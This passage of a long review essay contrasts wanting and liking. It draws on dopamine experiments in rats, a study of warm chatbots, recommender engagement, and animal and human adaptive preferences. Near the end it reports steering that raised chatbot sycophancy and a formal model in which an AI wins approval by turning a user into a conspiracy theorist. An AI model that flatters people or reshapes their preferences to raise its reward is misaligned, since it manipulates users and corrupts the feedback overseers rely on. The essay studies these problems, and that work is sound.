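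Economists call the gap between what people say they would pay and what they do pay hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's prices by how much those prices typically vary, which would cancel out the bias if the annotator exaggerated every price by the same proportion. It would not cancel out exaggeration that depends on the subject. For example, annotators might name high prices for safer medical advice because that seems responsible, but name accurate prices for better jokes. A model trained on these prices would then give safety more weight than the annotators would if they had to pay for it, though a developer might be happy with that result.

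Adjusting each person's scale also removes some real differences. Someone who cares intensely about all the answers ends up with the same typical score as someone who cares little about any of them. Monckton and colleagues made a similar adjustment by setting the doors' weight in proportion to the turkeys' body weight. This adjustment makes the physical task fairer, but it cannot show whether the effort feels equally hard to different birds.

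The mink also had time to learn what their effort got them. They spent a week at each door weight and could change their behaviour if a visit wasn't worth the effort. Annotators seldom act on the advice they put a price on. Having them pay real money would discourage careless or flattering prices, but it would not show them whether the advice works. It also would not make the price a measure of enjoyment, because even an animal's hard work is evidence that it wants something, not necessarily that it likes it.

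Franks's argument also applies to people. A student might pay to get the better of two finished essays but still have preferred to write the essay with some help. The price measures the difference in value between the two finished essays, so it leaves out any value the student places on doing the work.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future studies could give annotators a fixed budget or ask them to choose between lotteries. Even a budget of imaginary money would make the method more like the animal tests, because an annotator who spent most of it on a better joke would have less left for correcting the medical advice.

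## When wanting and liking come apart

Experiments on rats have shown that wanting a reward and liking it don't necessarily go together. A mink that pushes open a heavy door to reach a pool clearly wants to get in, but that doesn't prove it enjoys the swim. Most people would assume it does, and neuroscientists once made the same assumption about rewards in general. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that he believed this until the late 1980s.

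Animals usually want what they like. But researchers can make a rat work harder for sugar without any sign that it enjoys the sugar more. They can also remove a rat's interest in eating while it still appears to enjoy sweet tastes. So an animal's effort is incomplete evidence of enjoyment, and a person's repeated use of a chatbot may be too.

### Measuring wanting and liking

Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, point out that the traditional measures of reward (what an animal chooses, how much it consumes or how hard it works) all measure wanting. To conclude anything about pleasure from them, researchers have to assume that the animal likes each thing as much as it wants it. Welfare scientists' demand tests depend on the same assumption.

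Measuring liking requires a response to something the animal already has. In the taste reactivity test, a thin tube delivers a solution straight into a rat's mouth, so the rat doesn't have to approach, choose or work for anything. Researchers count its reactions, which are mainly rhythmic tongue movements for sugar, and gapes and headshakes for bitter quinine. Human babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born, before they can have learned to hide or fake a reaction. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle*, a 2026 study, still uses this test and notes that rodents, other primates and human infants share many of these reactions.

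The reactions depend on the animal's state as well as on the taste. A rat that fell ill after tasting something sweet will later gape at it. People who have had this experience say the food tastes as sweet as before but has become unpleasant. A rat short of salt reacts positively to very salty water that it would normally find disgusting.

In this research, wanting does not have to be conscious. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes an experiment in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine too low to feel. The users said both buttons gave salt water and that they were pressing the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Asking them what they wanted would have missed this preference, and counting their presses would have suggested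 a pleasure they did not report.

### Rats without dopamine

Many people still call dopamine, a chemical messenger, the brain's pleasure chemical. Good evidence supported this idea. Food, sex and addictive drugs all activate dopamine neurons, and a rat that loses most of these neurons will starve with food in front of it. The neuroscientist Roy Wise proposed that blocking dopamine takes the pleasure out of rewards.

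A rat may starve because it has lost its pleasure in food or because it has lost its motivation to get it. In their first attempt to distinguish the two, Berridge and Robinson found normal taste reactions in rats that had lost about 85% of their dopamine. But the remaining 15% might have been enough for pleasure, and they had not measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward. The reactions might also have been simple brainstem reflexes, which rats can produce even after surgeons disconnect the rest of the brain.

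In the 1998 study, Berridge and Robinson used a neurotoxin to destroy up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighbouring striatum. They then ran three tests:

1. They gave the rats sugar and quinine. The rats showed the normal positive reactions to sugar and the normal aversive reactions to quinine.
2. They paired a sweet taste with illness. The rats learned to react to it with disgust, which a brainstem reflex alone could not explain.
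3. They gave the rats diazepam, a sedative that makes food more palatable to normal rats. It increased the rats' positive reactions as usual.

Robinson and Berridge report that rats with 98–99% dopamine depletion never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Impaired movement probably does not explain this, because such animals can still walk, chew and swallow under some conditions. A welfare scientist judging by the rats' behaviour would have concluded that sugar was worthless to them, but their facial expressions suggested that they enjoyed it as much as ever.

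Studies of people have found similar results. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about getting them. In other studies that Robinson and Berridge cite, suppressing dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them.

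### More effort without more pleasure

If dopamine drives wanting, extra dopamine should make animals try harder without increasing their enjoyment. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) tested this in mice with a mutation that left them only 10% of the normal amount of a protein that clears dopamine away. As a result, they had 70% more dopamine in the gaps between neurons. They ate and drank more than ordinary mice. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner, paused less, resisted distractions better and needed fewer trials to learn. But they did not show stronger liking reactions to the taste of sugar.

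These mice had high dopamine throughout their lives, so their brains may have adapted in other ways. *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward* describes an experiment that avoided this problem by raising dopamine temporarily in rats. The rats first learned to press one of two levers for sugar pellets, and separately learned that a 30-second light came with free pellets. Researchers then injected amphetamine, which raises dopamine, into the nucleus accumbens at doses of 2, 10 or 20 micrograms, or gave an injection without the drug.

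Amphetamine made the light more effective at triggering presses on the sugar lever. The levers gave no sugar during the test, so the rats could not have been pressing because the pellets had become tastier. When the researchers tested reactions to sugar separately, amphetamine did not increase liking.

Rats eat eagerly while an electric current stimulates their lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in hunger. But Berridge and Robinson report that their reactions to the food become no more positive and, if anything, more aversive. An observer who judged only by how much the rats ate would conclude that they especially liked the food.

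Some researchers think dopamine controls how hard an animal will work rather than how much a particular reward attracts it. *Putting desire on a budget* describes work by Salamone and colleagues in which changing dopamine did not affect which of two freely available foods animals preferred. When the preferred food required work, raising dopamine made them willing to work harder for it. On this account, an animal might press a lever more often because work deters it less, even though the reward attracts it no more than before. Both accounts cast doubt on using effort to measure pleasure, and the effort account also casts some doubt on using it to measure wanting.

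### Rats that return to a shock

The most extreme experiment used something painful instead of sugar. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, injected rats' central amygdala, a brain region involved in both fear and reward, with a virus that makes neurons respond to light. Control rats received a similar virus without the light-sensitive protein.

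Each rat went into a chamber where a 9 cm metal rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out of the wall. When the rat came within 2 cm of the rod, a laser shone into its amygdala for as long as it stayed close, up to eight seconds. If it touched the rod, it got a shock.

The control rats touched the rod once or twice, then stayed as far away as they could. Most also kicked bedding at it, a normal defence against a threat. The stimulated rats took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched from each shock much as the control rats did, but usually returned within seconds or minutes. On the first day, 14 of 21 nibbled or chewed the rod. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats in that test repeatedly climbed over it to reach the rod.

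Surprisingly, the shock seems to have been part of what made the rod attractive, rather than something the rats put up with to get the laser. When they could get the laser by touching a harmless metal spout, only seven of 29 touched it much. A similar rod that triggered the laser without giving shocks did not attract them either.

The laser may also have dulled the pain. But the same stimulation made rats freeze for longer when they heard a tone that predicted an unavoidable foot shock, and a painkiller should have made them freeze for less time. Warlow and colleagues accept that some rats may have felt less pain in the mouth but doubt that this was the main cause.

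In *Wanting what hurts*, Nguyen and Berridge (2025) repeated the experiment with two groups of rats. The laser stimulated neurons of all types in 26 rats, and only neurons that carry the D1 type of dopamine receptor in another 19. Both groups took an average of about 14 shocks a day, compared with fewer than two for control rats. When the researchers turned the laser off on the fourth day, the average fell to three in the first group and two in the second. Both averages rose to about 11 when the laser came back on.

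About 60% of the rats in each group also worked for the laser alone, so the laser was more rewarding by itself in this study than in the first. But the rats that didn't work for the laser alone took nearly as many shocks from the rod as those that did. Any rat could also have received the laser without the pain by staying just short of the rod, but none did.

Warlow and colleagues call this perhaps the strongest evidence so far of wanting without any liking. That seems fair, though they could not measure liking directly, because a metal rod has no taste. They inferred that the rats did not like the rod because they flinched, and because they avoided it once the laser was off. They also distinguish wanting the rod from wanting to be hurt. The rats sniffed the rod closely and sometimes seemed to hold back a paw, as if they were fascinated by the rod but not by the shock.

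The laser could also determine which of two rewards rats chose. Control rats chose sugar and cocaine about equally often. Rats that received the laser with one of the rewards chose that reward 87% of the time, whether it was sugar or cocaine. A choice test would have recorded a strong preference in both cases.

### Do a rat's reactions measure pleasure?

These conclusions depend heavily on the taste reactivity test. Wise argued that the reactions are just part of eating and add little to a record of how much an animal consumes. Berridge and Robinson reply that reactions and consumption can each change without the other. A rat that has eaten its fill refuses more food, but doesn't show increased disgust at the taste. In another experiment, rats with damage to the amygdala did not drink salt water when their bodies needed salt, yet their reactions to it became more positive, as a healthy rat's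 would.

Evidence from licking is harder to dismiss. A rat licks sugar water in bursts, which become shorter if researchers dilute the sugar. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* points out that raclopride, a drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor, shortens the bursts in a similar way. This suggests that the drug makes sugar less pleasant, although it does not change taste reactions.

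According to *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, the two tests differ because a licking rat has to approach the spout and keep drinking voluntarily, so licking depends on both wanting and liking. Delivering the liquid through a tube into the mouth removes the need to approach. This explanation is reasonable, but it assumes that taste reactions are the better measure of pleasure, which is part of what the critics dispute. The ratings from people with little dopamine provide more independent support because they don't rely on interpreting a rat's tongue movements.

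Tongue movements are good evidence that a rat's brain evaluates sugar positively, but less direct evidence of what the rat feels. Berridge and Robinson write 'liking' in quotation marks and say that reward need not be a conscious experience. A welfare scientist who cares about conscious pleasure also needs an argument from animals' similarity to humans, like the one Brambell made about suffering.

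### What this means for welfare tests

Demand tests are still useful despite the brain experiments. Those experiments used lesions, drugs, mutations and lasers, and farm animals have none of these. According to Berridge and Robinson, hunger and morphine-like drugs normally increase both wanting and liking. When a healthy mink works hard to reach a pool, it is still reasonable to guess that it enjoys the pool.

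However, researchers should be more cautious under some ordinary conditions. Wanting tends to surge when an animal meets a cue it associates with a reward, and Robinson and Berridge write that stress, appetite and excitement can strengthen the surge. In a test apparatus, the lever, the light and the door are all such cues. An animal from stressful housing might therefore work harder than a calm one without enjoying the reward more. This is an inference from the brain research, and none of these experiments tested it on farm animals.

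An animal's effort can also reflect an outdated idea of the reward. Berridge and Robinson describe experiments by Dickinson and Balleine in which rats learned to work for a food. The researchers then made the food unpleasant by pairing it with illness somewhere else. When tested without food, the rats often kept working as hard as before. They adjusted once they had tasted the food again and found they disliked it. Welfare researchers can reduce this problem by letting animals experience each reward in their current condition before measuring how hard they will work for it.

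Strong wanting can matter for welfare even without much liking. Dawkins's caged bird with an urge to migrate might suffer because it can't leave, whether or not it would enjoy the journey. If so, giving an animal what it works for could relieve frustration without adding much pleasure. We can't tell from how hard the animal works alone whether it would gain pleasure or relief from frustration, and a farmer might be able to relieve frustration more cheaply by removing the cue that provokes it.

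The conditioned place preference test seems closer to a measure of liking. Franks recommends it because the animal does not have to work. If an animal later prefers the compartment where it had an experience, such as eating a food or receiving a drug, researchers conclude that the experience was rewarding.

But they still record approach. The compartment has become a cue for the experience, and cues can attract an animal through wanting alone. In one experiment, Nguyen and Berridge placed a scent, such as vanilla, under the shock rod, then let the rats choose between a chamber with that scent and one with a scent from their home cage. The rats with D1 stimulation spent 571 seconds with the rod's scent and 329 with the home-cage scent. (The rats with general stimulation showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically reliable.) Someone who did not know the rats' history would probably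 infer that the rod's scent reminded them of something pleasant.

Animal scientists have no equivalent of the taste test for measuring how much an animal likes a pool, a nest or a companion. Demand and place preferences are evidence of motivation, but scientists need some other sign of how the animal feels once it has what it wanted.

### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

AI developers face the same problem when they treat users coming back as evidence that they are satisfied. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) took the distinction between wanting and liking directly from addiction research and tested whether the two separate when people talk to an AI system that behaves like a friend.

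The team took Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity when added to it. Adding the vector made the model warmer. It joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. Subtracting the vector made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five strengths from −1 to +1, where 0 left the model unchanged. Simulated requests such as "act more like a tool" barely affected a strongly steered model but easily changed the behaviour of models given only written instructions.

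The main experiment enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and race. Each was randomly assigned a model of one strength and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotions and personal lives, and half discussed UK policy. The researchers also varied whether the model remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most results.

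People rated the model after every conversation and answered questions about attachment every Friday. The table compares the two warmer settings with the two colder ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average advantage of the warmer models | Over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | 7.4 points | The advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from zero | No clear change in the difference |
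| Feeling understood by the model | 10.3 points | Fell in all groups, and faster with warmer models |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points | Rose in all groups, and faster with warmer models |

People also liked the warmer models more, by 5.4 points on average. At the end of the study, those who had used a warmer model were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, by 5.8 points after adjusting for their answers at the start.

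The warmer models' advantage shrank because ratings of how engaging they were fell by 0.17 points per session, while the colder models' ratings rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people finding the colder models more engaging, so people tiring of a friendly chatbot can't fully explain it. The result is a problem for developers who rely on first impressions.

Appeal and attachment both peaked when the model was steered toward warmth at a strength of 0.5, and fell at a strength of 1. Kirk and colleagues compared the steered model with 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as the steered model at a strength of 0.28. Current models may be warmer or colder.

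The steering also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In separate tests, the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at a steering strength of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The main experiment didn't use strengths that extreme, but sycophancy rose across its narrower range too. Some of the warmer models' appeal may therefore have come from flattery, a confound much like the ones in Dawkins's comparison of cages and outdoor runs.

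### Did people want it more while liking it less?

Kirk and colleagues used ratings of likeability and engagement to measure liking, and sadness at the end of each week to measure wanting. Sadness is an odd measure of wanting. Like the liking ratings, it was self-reported, with participants agreeing or disagreeing with a sentence about their feelings, whereas a rat shows that it wants sugar by pressing a lever. Sadness also rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the model, so some of the increase could be an ordinary reaction to an ending.

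The closest thing to an animal preference test came after the study. The researchers told people that the servers would shut down and let them either finish immediately or spend a little unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI. Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than the others (66 points versus 36).

People said goodbye most often to moderately warm models, but they also did so fairly often to the coldest model, so the warmer and colder models did not differ reliably on average. Saying goodbye was the only measure that involved giving something up, so that kind of evidence only partly supports the main conclusion.

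The researchers then sorted people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less resemble the rats at the shock rod, in a much milder form. But wanting and liking tended to move together. Liking fell for about 41% of people and wanting rose for about 68%, so about 28% would have been in this group if the two trends had been unrelated. The grouping also depended only on the direction of each trend, and a tiny fall counted the same as a large one.

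The random assignment provides better evidence. The share of people in this group was about 4 percentage points higher with the warmer models than with the colder ones, or one extra person for every 23 exposed. Emotional conversations had about the same effect compared with political ones. Among people who had both a warmer model and emotional conversations, there was one extra case for every 11 compared with people who had neither. These are modest effects from short daily conversations that people were paid to have. They could be larger or smaller among people who choose how long to talk.

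People did not appear to gain lasting benefits. Immediately after a conversation, the warmer models improved mood slightly more than the colder ones, by 2.5 points, but this effect faded over the month. By the end, the difference in emotional health was zero, with a margin of about 0.05 standard deviations either way. The difference in social health (loneliness and social connection) was also too small to distinguish from zero. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

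This comparison found that warmth added nothing detectable to people's wellbeing, but it could not show how they would have fared without a chatbot. For that, Kirk and colleagues used a second study of 1,506 people who had only one session with the AI and returned about a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

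### How far the comparison with the brain goes

The rat experiments identify a mechanism because researchers changed dopamine or stimulated particular neurons and found that wanting changed while liking did not. Kirk and colleagues changed a chatbot and asked people how they felt. Their results fit the idea that repeated contact strengthens wanting, but they do not show that a chatbot affects dopamine, or that the participants' sadness and a rat's lever pressing have the same cause.

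Kirk and colleagues also point out differences between this pattern and addiction. Larger doses of an addictive drug typically deepen dependence, while the warmest chatbot put people off. Severe addiction involves pursuing something despite serious harm, which they did not find in this general population. They suggest that displacement may be a better description, meaning that time with the chatbot crowds out healthier activities. In human friendships too, excitement often fades as attachment grows, and this isn't usually considered a disorder. Kirk and colleagues answer that people in a healthy friendship should also come to feel better understood, whereas these participants came to feel less understood.

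The behavioural finding matters for AI training whatever happens in the brain. Developers usually collect preferences after a single conversation, when the warmer models had their largest advantage in engagement. A reward model trained on those preferences would overestimate how engaging people find warmer models after a month. Counting how often people return instead might mislead developers in a different way, because people can return to something they no longer enjoy much.

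### Engagement in recommender systems

Social media companies have relied on this kind of evidence for longer than chatbot companies. Their recommender systems usually choose which posts or videos to show each person by predicting engagement, such as clicks, likes, shares and time spent watching. These signals resemble an animal's approaches and lever presses. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that preferences inferred from behaviour mix values with impulse, social pressure and addiction, and that nothing in the data separates them. For example, someone who scrolls for an hour because they feel close to their friends produces much the same record as someone who can't stop.

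Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem. Each user has an impulsive system, which responds to whatever comes next, and a deliberate system, which considers whether more viewing is worthwhile. The platform in the model aims only to help its users, but it can measure only their engagement.

A simplified example shows how engagement can mislead even this platform. Suppose six videos are each worth one unit more to a user than anything else they could do with the time, and every video after those leaves them one unit worse off. After each video, they continue on impulse with probability p. Otherwise, the deliberate system decides, and it stops once they have watched six. On average, they watch p/(1 − p) extra videos.

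| Chance that impulse carries the user on | Average number of videos | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 5 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 |
| 90% | 15 | −3 |

At 80%, the user watches more than at 50% but benefits less. At 90%, the deliberate system can foresee that the visit will be a net loss, so the user may not open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues show that platform changes can steadily increase engagement until users suddenly quit.

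Engagement can also rise because the platform has improved. If it offered ten worthwhile videos and kept the chance at 50%, the user would watch 11 and gain nine units. If viewing rose from seven videos to ten or 11, the platform's operators could not tell from that number alone whether they had helped the user. The model's two systems do not correspond exactly to wanting and liking, since the deliberate system may value learning or friendship as well as pleasure. But treating engagement as a measure of benefit is similar to treating lever presses as a measure of enjoyment.

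Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They asked users about the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order. The ranking showed people more emotional posts and more posts hostile to political opponents, which users said made them feel worse about the other side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected.

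The researchers also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced angry and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. People can also be wrong about their own behaviour, like the cocaine users who said they were pressing both buttons equally. A platform would learn more by recording both what users say they want and what they click on, and examining where the two differ.

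## Preferences that depend on experience and on the experimenter

Even an accurate record of an individual's preferences describes them only at one time, after a particular set of experiences. Dawkins's caged hens tended to choose a cage over an outdoor run until they had spent a few minutes in the run. Other effects of experience last much longer. People who keep animals or build AI systems often provide the experience, so they may be measuring a preference they helped to create.

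### Sows and unfamiliar floors

Farmers often move a pregnant sow from a room with a concrete floor to a crate with a different floor shortly before she gives birth. Phillips, Fraser and Thompson (1996), in *Sow Preference for Types of Flooring in Farrowing Crates*, gave nine such sows free access to three crates that differed only in their floors, which were solid concrete, plastic-coated rods and galvanised steel rods. The researchers divided the feed among the crates so that every sow had to visit all three. A camera recorded each sow's position every three minutes until 13 days after she gave birth, and the researchers compared the time sows spent resting on each floor.

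Around the time they gave birth, the sows strongly preferred concrete, the floor they knew. By the second week after birth, the preference had weakened and was no longer statistically clear (P ≈ 0.16, compared with P < 0.005 at first). It probably persisted, since most of the sows still rested mainly on concrete, and a moderate preference is easy to miss with only nine animals.

The sows had gained experience of the other floors by then, but they had also given birth and begun nursing, and either change could explain the result. Phillips and colleagues therefore tested another 18 sows, which first spent a week living on one of the three floors. Before they gave birth, their choices differed:

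- Of the six sows that had lived on concrete, five chose concrete most of the time.
- Of the six that had lived on steel, four used steel more than either of the other floors.
- The six that had lived on plastic made little use of it, but they used concrete less and steel more than the concrete group did.

The plastic group's choices suggest that the sows' experience with plastic floors carried over to steel ones. Both floors consisted of parallel rods with gaps between them, so practice on one may have made the other easier to use. Fraser and Matthews suggest that sows may need long exposure to a surface before they can walk, lie down and get up on it with confidence.

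The sows' preferences could still change after they had gained experience. Six sows preferred steel before giving birth, but during the birth and the days just after, four switched to concrete and two to plastic. Phillips and colleagues suggest that steel felt cold against the sow's udder, which becomes warmer just before birth. An experiment on floor temperature by Phillips, Fraser and Pawluczuk fits this explanation. For three days from the start of birth, sows rested most on a floor heated to 35°C. They had no clear preference over the next three days, and in the second week they preferred the coolest floor, at 22°C.

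### Foods first met when hungry

An animal's state when it learns about something can affect its preferences long afterwards. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004) trained 12 wild-caught starlings to peck two coloured keys for food. The birds learned to use one key when they were hungry and the other after they had eaten. Both keys gave the same food and the same number of rewards. When the researchers later offered both keys together, the starlings preferred the one they had learned to use when hungry.

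In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik trained starlings to get food from one key when hungry and another when well fed. The key from the well-fed sessions delivered food after 10 seconds, and the key from the hungry sessions took 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds. The starlings sometimes preferred the key from the hungry sessions even when it was slower, depending on how much longer they had to wait. How hungry they were when they chose made no difference.

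Locusts do much the same. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) describes an experiment in which locusts were given peppermint-flavoured grass when hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when less hungry. They later behaved as if they preferred peppermint. When the researchers swapped the flavours, the preference reversed, so it cannot have come from the taste of peppermint.

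Hard work during training can have a similar effect. *Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes starlings that had to make either four or 16 one-metre flights for the same reward. They later preferred the signal they associated with 16 flights. The choice no longer required any flights, so this preference does not mean that they liked flying back and forth. *Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022), a review of this research, reports that the birds showed no such preference when the training options differed in waiting time instead of work.

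These choices look irrational because the animal gives up more for the same food, or favours one of two identical rewards. They make more sense if the animal remembers how much a food helped it. Suppose a pellet is worth three units to a starling when it is hungry and one unit when it is well fed. A bird that remembers those values will choose the key it used when hungry, even though both keys now give it the same benefit. Kacelnik and colleagues trace the underlying idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man.

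They argue that the habit probably serves animals well in the wild, where eating tends to bring larger benefits when animals are hungry or food is scarce. A starling that remembers which foods helped most will usually remember the right ones. The experiments break this link by feeding the bird before it meets one of the keys, which changes its hunger for reasons unrelated to the quality of the food.

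Preferences also depend on which other options were present during learning. In one experiment that Kacelnik and colleagues review, starlings learned about key A (a 5-second wait) and key B (10 seconds) in one setting, and key C (10 seconds) and key D (20 seconds) in another. The keys appeared one at a time, so the birds had no choices to make. When the researchers later offered B and C together, the birds preferred C, which had been the better key in its setting. When C took 14 seconds instead, they were indifferent between B and C, so having been the better option was worth about four seconds of extra waiting. The birds could tell these two waits apart, because they preferred B when they had learned about both keys in the same setting.

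Experimenters can teach an animal to choose less food. Cuttlefish normally choose two shrimps over one. Kuo and Chiao (2020), in *Learned valuation during forage decision-making in cuttlefish*, first offered them one shrimp or none, six times in a row, and rewarded them for choosing the shrimp. Afterwards, the cuttlefish chose one shrimp over two significantly more often. Fullness does not explain the change, because cuttlefish that ate six small shrimps without making any choices still preferred two.

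Welfare researchers also have to introduce animals to the options before a test, so they could create such preferences by accident. If pigs are introduced to one food before breakfast and another after it, they may acquire a preference that has little to do with either food.

### What animals want in poor conditions

Poor conditions can also stop an animal from wanting something it would otherwise want. Researchers generally presume that sugar water is rewarding to any pig or horse, but Franks cites studies in which it did not motivate animals with poor welfare. Scientists call a loss of interest or pleasure in rewards anhedonia. Drinking less sugar water does not by itself show whether an animal wants the sugar less or likes it less. Either way, a farmer who runs a choice test in a bad barn could conclude that sugar water has no value to pigs and miss the more important finding that something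 is wrong with the barn.

The way researchers describe a result can hide this problem. Franks imagines an experiment in which blue crabs avoid a plastic cube dropped into their tank. The researchers could report that blue crabs dislike novelty, or that blue crabs living in small, barren tanks dislike unnatural objects. Both descriptions fit the data, but the first would discourage people from giving new objects to any crab, and the second would prompt them to try a better tank.

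The best-known example of housing changing what animals want has not been consistently replicated. Research in the 1960s found that rats would work hard to get opioids. In 1978 Alexander, Coambs and Hadaway compared rats kept alone in small cages with rats living together in a large, varied enclosure. According to Franks, the rats' strong motivation for opioids turned into an aversion in the better housing. But Petrie concluded in 1996 that housing was not the most important influence on how much morphine rats of the same general type drank. The 1978 study is a good reason to test animals in more than one kind of housing, but it is weak evidence that good housing reliably removes the desire for drugs.

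Pain is a firmer example. Researchers use an animal's motivation to take painkillers as evidence that it is in pain, because a healthy animal has much less reason to want them. If lame hens seek out a painkiller, that doesn't mean all hens need it to live well. But it would be unkind to withhold the drug from lame hens just because they only want it due to their poor condition. The farmer should relieve the pain now and treat the lameness, after which the hens should want the drug less.

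### Satisfying a want or changing it

Some cases are less clear than lameness. Franks asks how researchers can tell which wants to accommodate and which to try to change. Franks and colleagues found that some rats worked much harder than others to keep their surroundings dark, which is safer for a rat. Those rats were also the least stressed, judging by their droppings. The other rats may have different personalities and not need activities related to safety, or they may be coping badly and would benefit from becoming more like the rats that worked harder.

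Scientists already treat curiosity in both of these ways. Researchers who study animal personality record how much each bird explores a new room, and regard bold and shy birds as different individuals. Researchers who run open-field tests, which measure how an animal explores an unfamiliar, mostly empty space, often treat a lack of exploration as a sign of anxiety. The behaviour may be identical in the two kinds of study, but the researchers have different ideas of how a healthy animal behaves.

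For thousands of years, breeders have been changing what animals want. They selected docile animals, which are less motivated to flee from people or escape confinement, and dogs with strong urges to herd, chase or retrieve. A docile cow probably finds life on a farm less frightening than a wild one would, so the change may have benefited her as well as the farmer. But if she stays when given the chance to leave, her choice partly reflects generations of breeding by people who wanted docile cattle.

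Franks takes this further by imagining a pig that wants to live in a gestation stall, a crate too narrow for a pregnant sow to turn around in. Gene editing and advances in neuroscience may make such a pig possible. She might choose the stall over an open pen every time, push a heavy door to get in, and show a rise in stress hormones when shut out. The stall would be good for her by the same measures researchers used to establish the value of a pool to mink.

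The argument for accepting that conclusion is serious. If she enjoys the stall and stays healthy, it is hard to say what she is missing, and moving her to a field might frighten her. But confinement could weaken her body whatever she wants, and she would have lost the capacity to enjoy exploring, nesting and company. Which consideration should count most depends on what makes a pig's life go well. Researchers cannot answer that question from her choices, because breeders set out to produce them, and more trials or heavier doors would only confirm that the breeders had succeeded.

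Medication, training and better housing change an existing animal, whereas breeding determines which animals will exist. The docile cow was bred to be docile, so breeders did not change her from a wilder animal. This makes it harder to say that they wronged her, but it does not make her preferences better evidence about whether the farm is a good place for cattle.

### Adaptive preferences in people

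Philosophers call a preference adaptive when someone forms it by adjusting to a lack of options. Jon Elster illustrated this with the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people who have long been poor or subordinate and may ask for little because they have learned to expect little. Giving such people everything they ask for could still leave them badly off.

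The main objection to calling a preference "adaptive" is that the label allows outsiders to overrule the people they are supposed to be helping. A woman who follows a restrictive custom may value it, or may have judged correctly that the consequences of breaking it would be too severe. Adapting can also be healthy, as when someone who can no longer run comes to love swimming. A critic of adaptive preferences therefore needs a way to distinguish the harmful cases from the others.

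Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences do not provide a standard for deciding which of them should count. Economists and philosophers have proposed counting only the choices people would make with full information, or excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. But someone still has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions to exclude. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish a change of values that the person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. This is a sensible aim, and it is easier to pursue with people than with pigs because people can explain why they changed their minds. However, whatever changed their preferences may also have changed the standards they use when they reflect.

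### When a system can change what its user wants

Breeders change what animals want on purpose, but an AI system could change what people want without anyone intending it, because training might reward the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The usual model of an AI system that acts over time is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the action changes the situation, and a fixed reward function gives the step a score. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and θ determines how the person scores each step. A system that tries to please the person at every moment then maximises

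U = Σ R<sub>θₜ</sub>(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here sₜ is the situation, aₜ is the system's action, and θₜ is the person's state at step t. The sum covers all the steps the system plans for.

In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob does not want to see them, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then gives every further exposure a score of 100. If doing nothing scores zero, the totals are as follows:

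| Number of steps | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 |

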